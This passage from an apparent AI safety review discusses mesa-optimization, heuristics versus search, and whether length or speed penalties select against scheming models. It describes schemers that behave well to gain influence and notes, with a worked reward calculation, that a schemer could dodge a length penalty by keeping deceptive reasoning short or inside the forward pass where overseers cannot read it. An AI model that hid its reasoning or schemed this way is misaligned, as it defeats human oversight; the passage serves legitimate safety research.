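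Learning more about the world wouldn't correct the lander, since it has correctly found the red ground. A speed penalty wouldn't help either, because the lander's rules already take almost no computation. An interpretability tool that looks for a search and reads its objective also wouldn't help, because the lander doesn't run a search.

Barnett argues that an agent built this way could become very capable. Its rules could call on specialised routines, including powerful searches for proofs or travel routes, and a simple rule could still select the wrong one. Hubinger replied in the comments that such an agent fits the mesa-optimization framework, with an objective that switches between cases. He also thought a system probably needs optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain. Barnett objected that calling every set of rules an objective makes the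 term uninformative.

The disagreement is partly about scale. A lander following thruster rules can destroy itself, but unlike a planner, it can't invent a new way to reach red ground when a wall blocks its path. In a related argument for heuristics, Vendrov suspects that, at the same level of capability, search is more brittle than control and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations, although he allows that both could be lethal at high enough capability.

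This seems plausible for actions far outside normal behaviour, because a search can find and choose an option that training never rewarded or punished. But Vendrov offers it as an intuition, and the chess evidence includes failures caused by heuristics rather than search. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the network's look-ahead often found the right move, but a learned preference for safe play overrode it. An error in a heuristic may also be widespread, since one bad rule can affect every situation that triggers it. Removing search probably limits how novel a system's failures can be, but not how often they happen or how much damage its ordinary actions can do.

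### What length penalties do to motives

Developers now penalise language models for long written reasoning, which raises the question of whether this penalty also changes the motives that training selects. Most recent work on this is theoretical. *The behavioral selection model* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the principle that training selects a motive through the behaviour it produces. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three kinds of motive that can all earn nearly the highest possible reward. A model may pursue reward or something close to it, be a schemer that behaves well to gain influence for another purpose, or have a mixture of narrower motives that together produce the right behaviour.

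Since all three earn similar rewards, reward alone can't distinguish them well. Yet *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that models which behave almost identically in training may act very differently once people use them. It adds that the original account leaves out how a model's motives might change when the model reflects on them.

A penalty on the length of written reasoning could separate the three kinds if schemers wrote more than the other two. One commenter on the 2025 post argued that training selects against slow thinking only if the slowness lowers the reward. On this view, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't select against a schemer for being slow, because a long correct answer gets the same reward as a short one. A length penalty does, but only for reasoning that the model writes down.

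The pressure may still be weak. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with the reward

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Here accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number z is how many standard deviations an answer's length lies above the average for correct answers to the same problem, α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 500 tokens. A correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.9. Adding 500 tokens to that answer lowers the reward to about 0.85, but adding just ten tokens of deceptive reasoning lowers it only to 0.899. That difference would be hard to detect among ordinary variations in length.

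A schemer could also avoid the penalty by keeping its conclusion or reasoning inside the forward pass, which is harder for overseers to read. Lengthy planning, such as inventing a consistent cover story, would take more text to write out, so the penalty should discourage elaborate schemes more than a brief decision to cooperate for now.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* considers a similar choice between two kinds of reward-seeking model. One cares only about reward in the current episode, so it has no reason to hide its behaviour to protect its future use. The other also cares about reward in later episodes and is essentially a schemer. According to the post, it isn't obvious which kind training will produce in the near future. A length penalty might favour the first, since it has less to think about, but the size of that effect is unknown. To measure it,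 researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without the penalty, then compare how they behave when they appear to be unsupervised.

### What safety would cost in capability

Developers already have commercial reasons to reduce computation, as Colognese points out, so a mild speed penalty might be easy to adopt. The penalty need not make single answers less accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that they are most accurate at an intermediate length of reasoning.

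Stronger penalties would reduce capability more. Carlsmith discusses putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, and making them plan in text that people can read. He notes that some of these measures come close to just using less capable models. Using less capable models would also reduce the risk of scheming, but a developer who did so might fall behind competitors who didn't.

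*Musings on the Speed Prior* adds an example from physics. The equations of the standard model of particle physics fit on a single page, but working out what they imply can take enormous computation. A strong preference for speed could steer a model away from descriptions like this, which are compact but slow to use. Hubinger replies that fast methods may work better for many everyday phenomena, including human behaviour.

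Another way to discourage internal optimizers is to restrict tasks, by building many separate services that each do a narrow task instead of training one general system. Hubinger and colleagues propose this because search is less useful when the training tasks are less varied. The toy model in *Physics of RL* also predicts that less varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking less likely. Developers could also avoid tasks that require predicting people. People often plan towards goals, so a network that learns to model their planning might reuse the same machinery for its own planning.

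The main drawback is that narrow services can't handle problems that nobody anticipated. A document translator and a delivery scheduler may both work well, but neither can respond to a new kind of emergency. Connecting many services could restore some flexibility, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that together they might match a general system. But any of the services could still contain an optimizer, and a chain of services that propose, score and choose plans would be running a search even if no single service did.

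Developers could instead write the search themselves, as they did for AlphaZero, and use training only to supply the objective. This puts less pressure on a network to learn a hidden search, and it lets people inspect the search procedure directly. The learned objective could still be wrong in situations that training didn't cover. For example, a hand-written planner with an objective learned from red landing pads might also head for the red crater.
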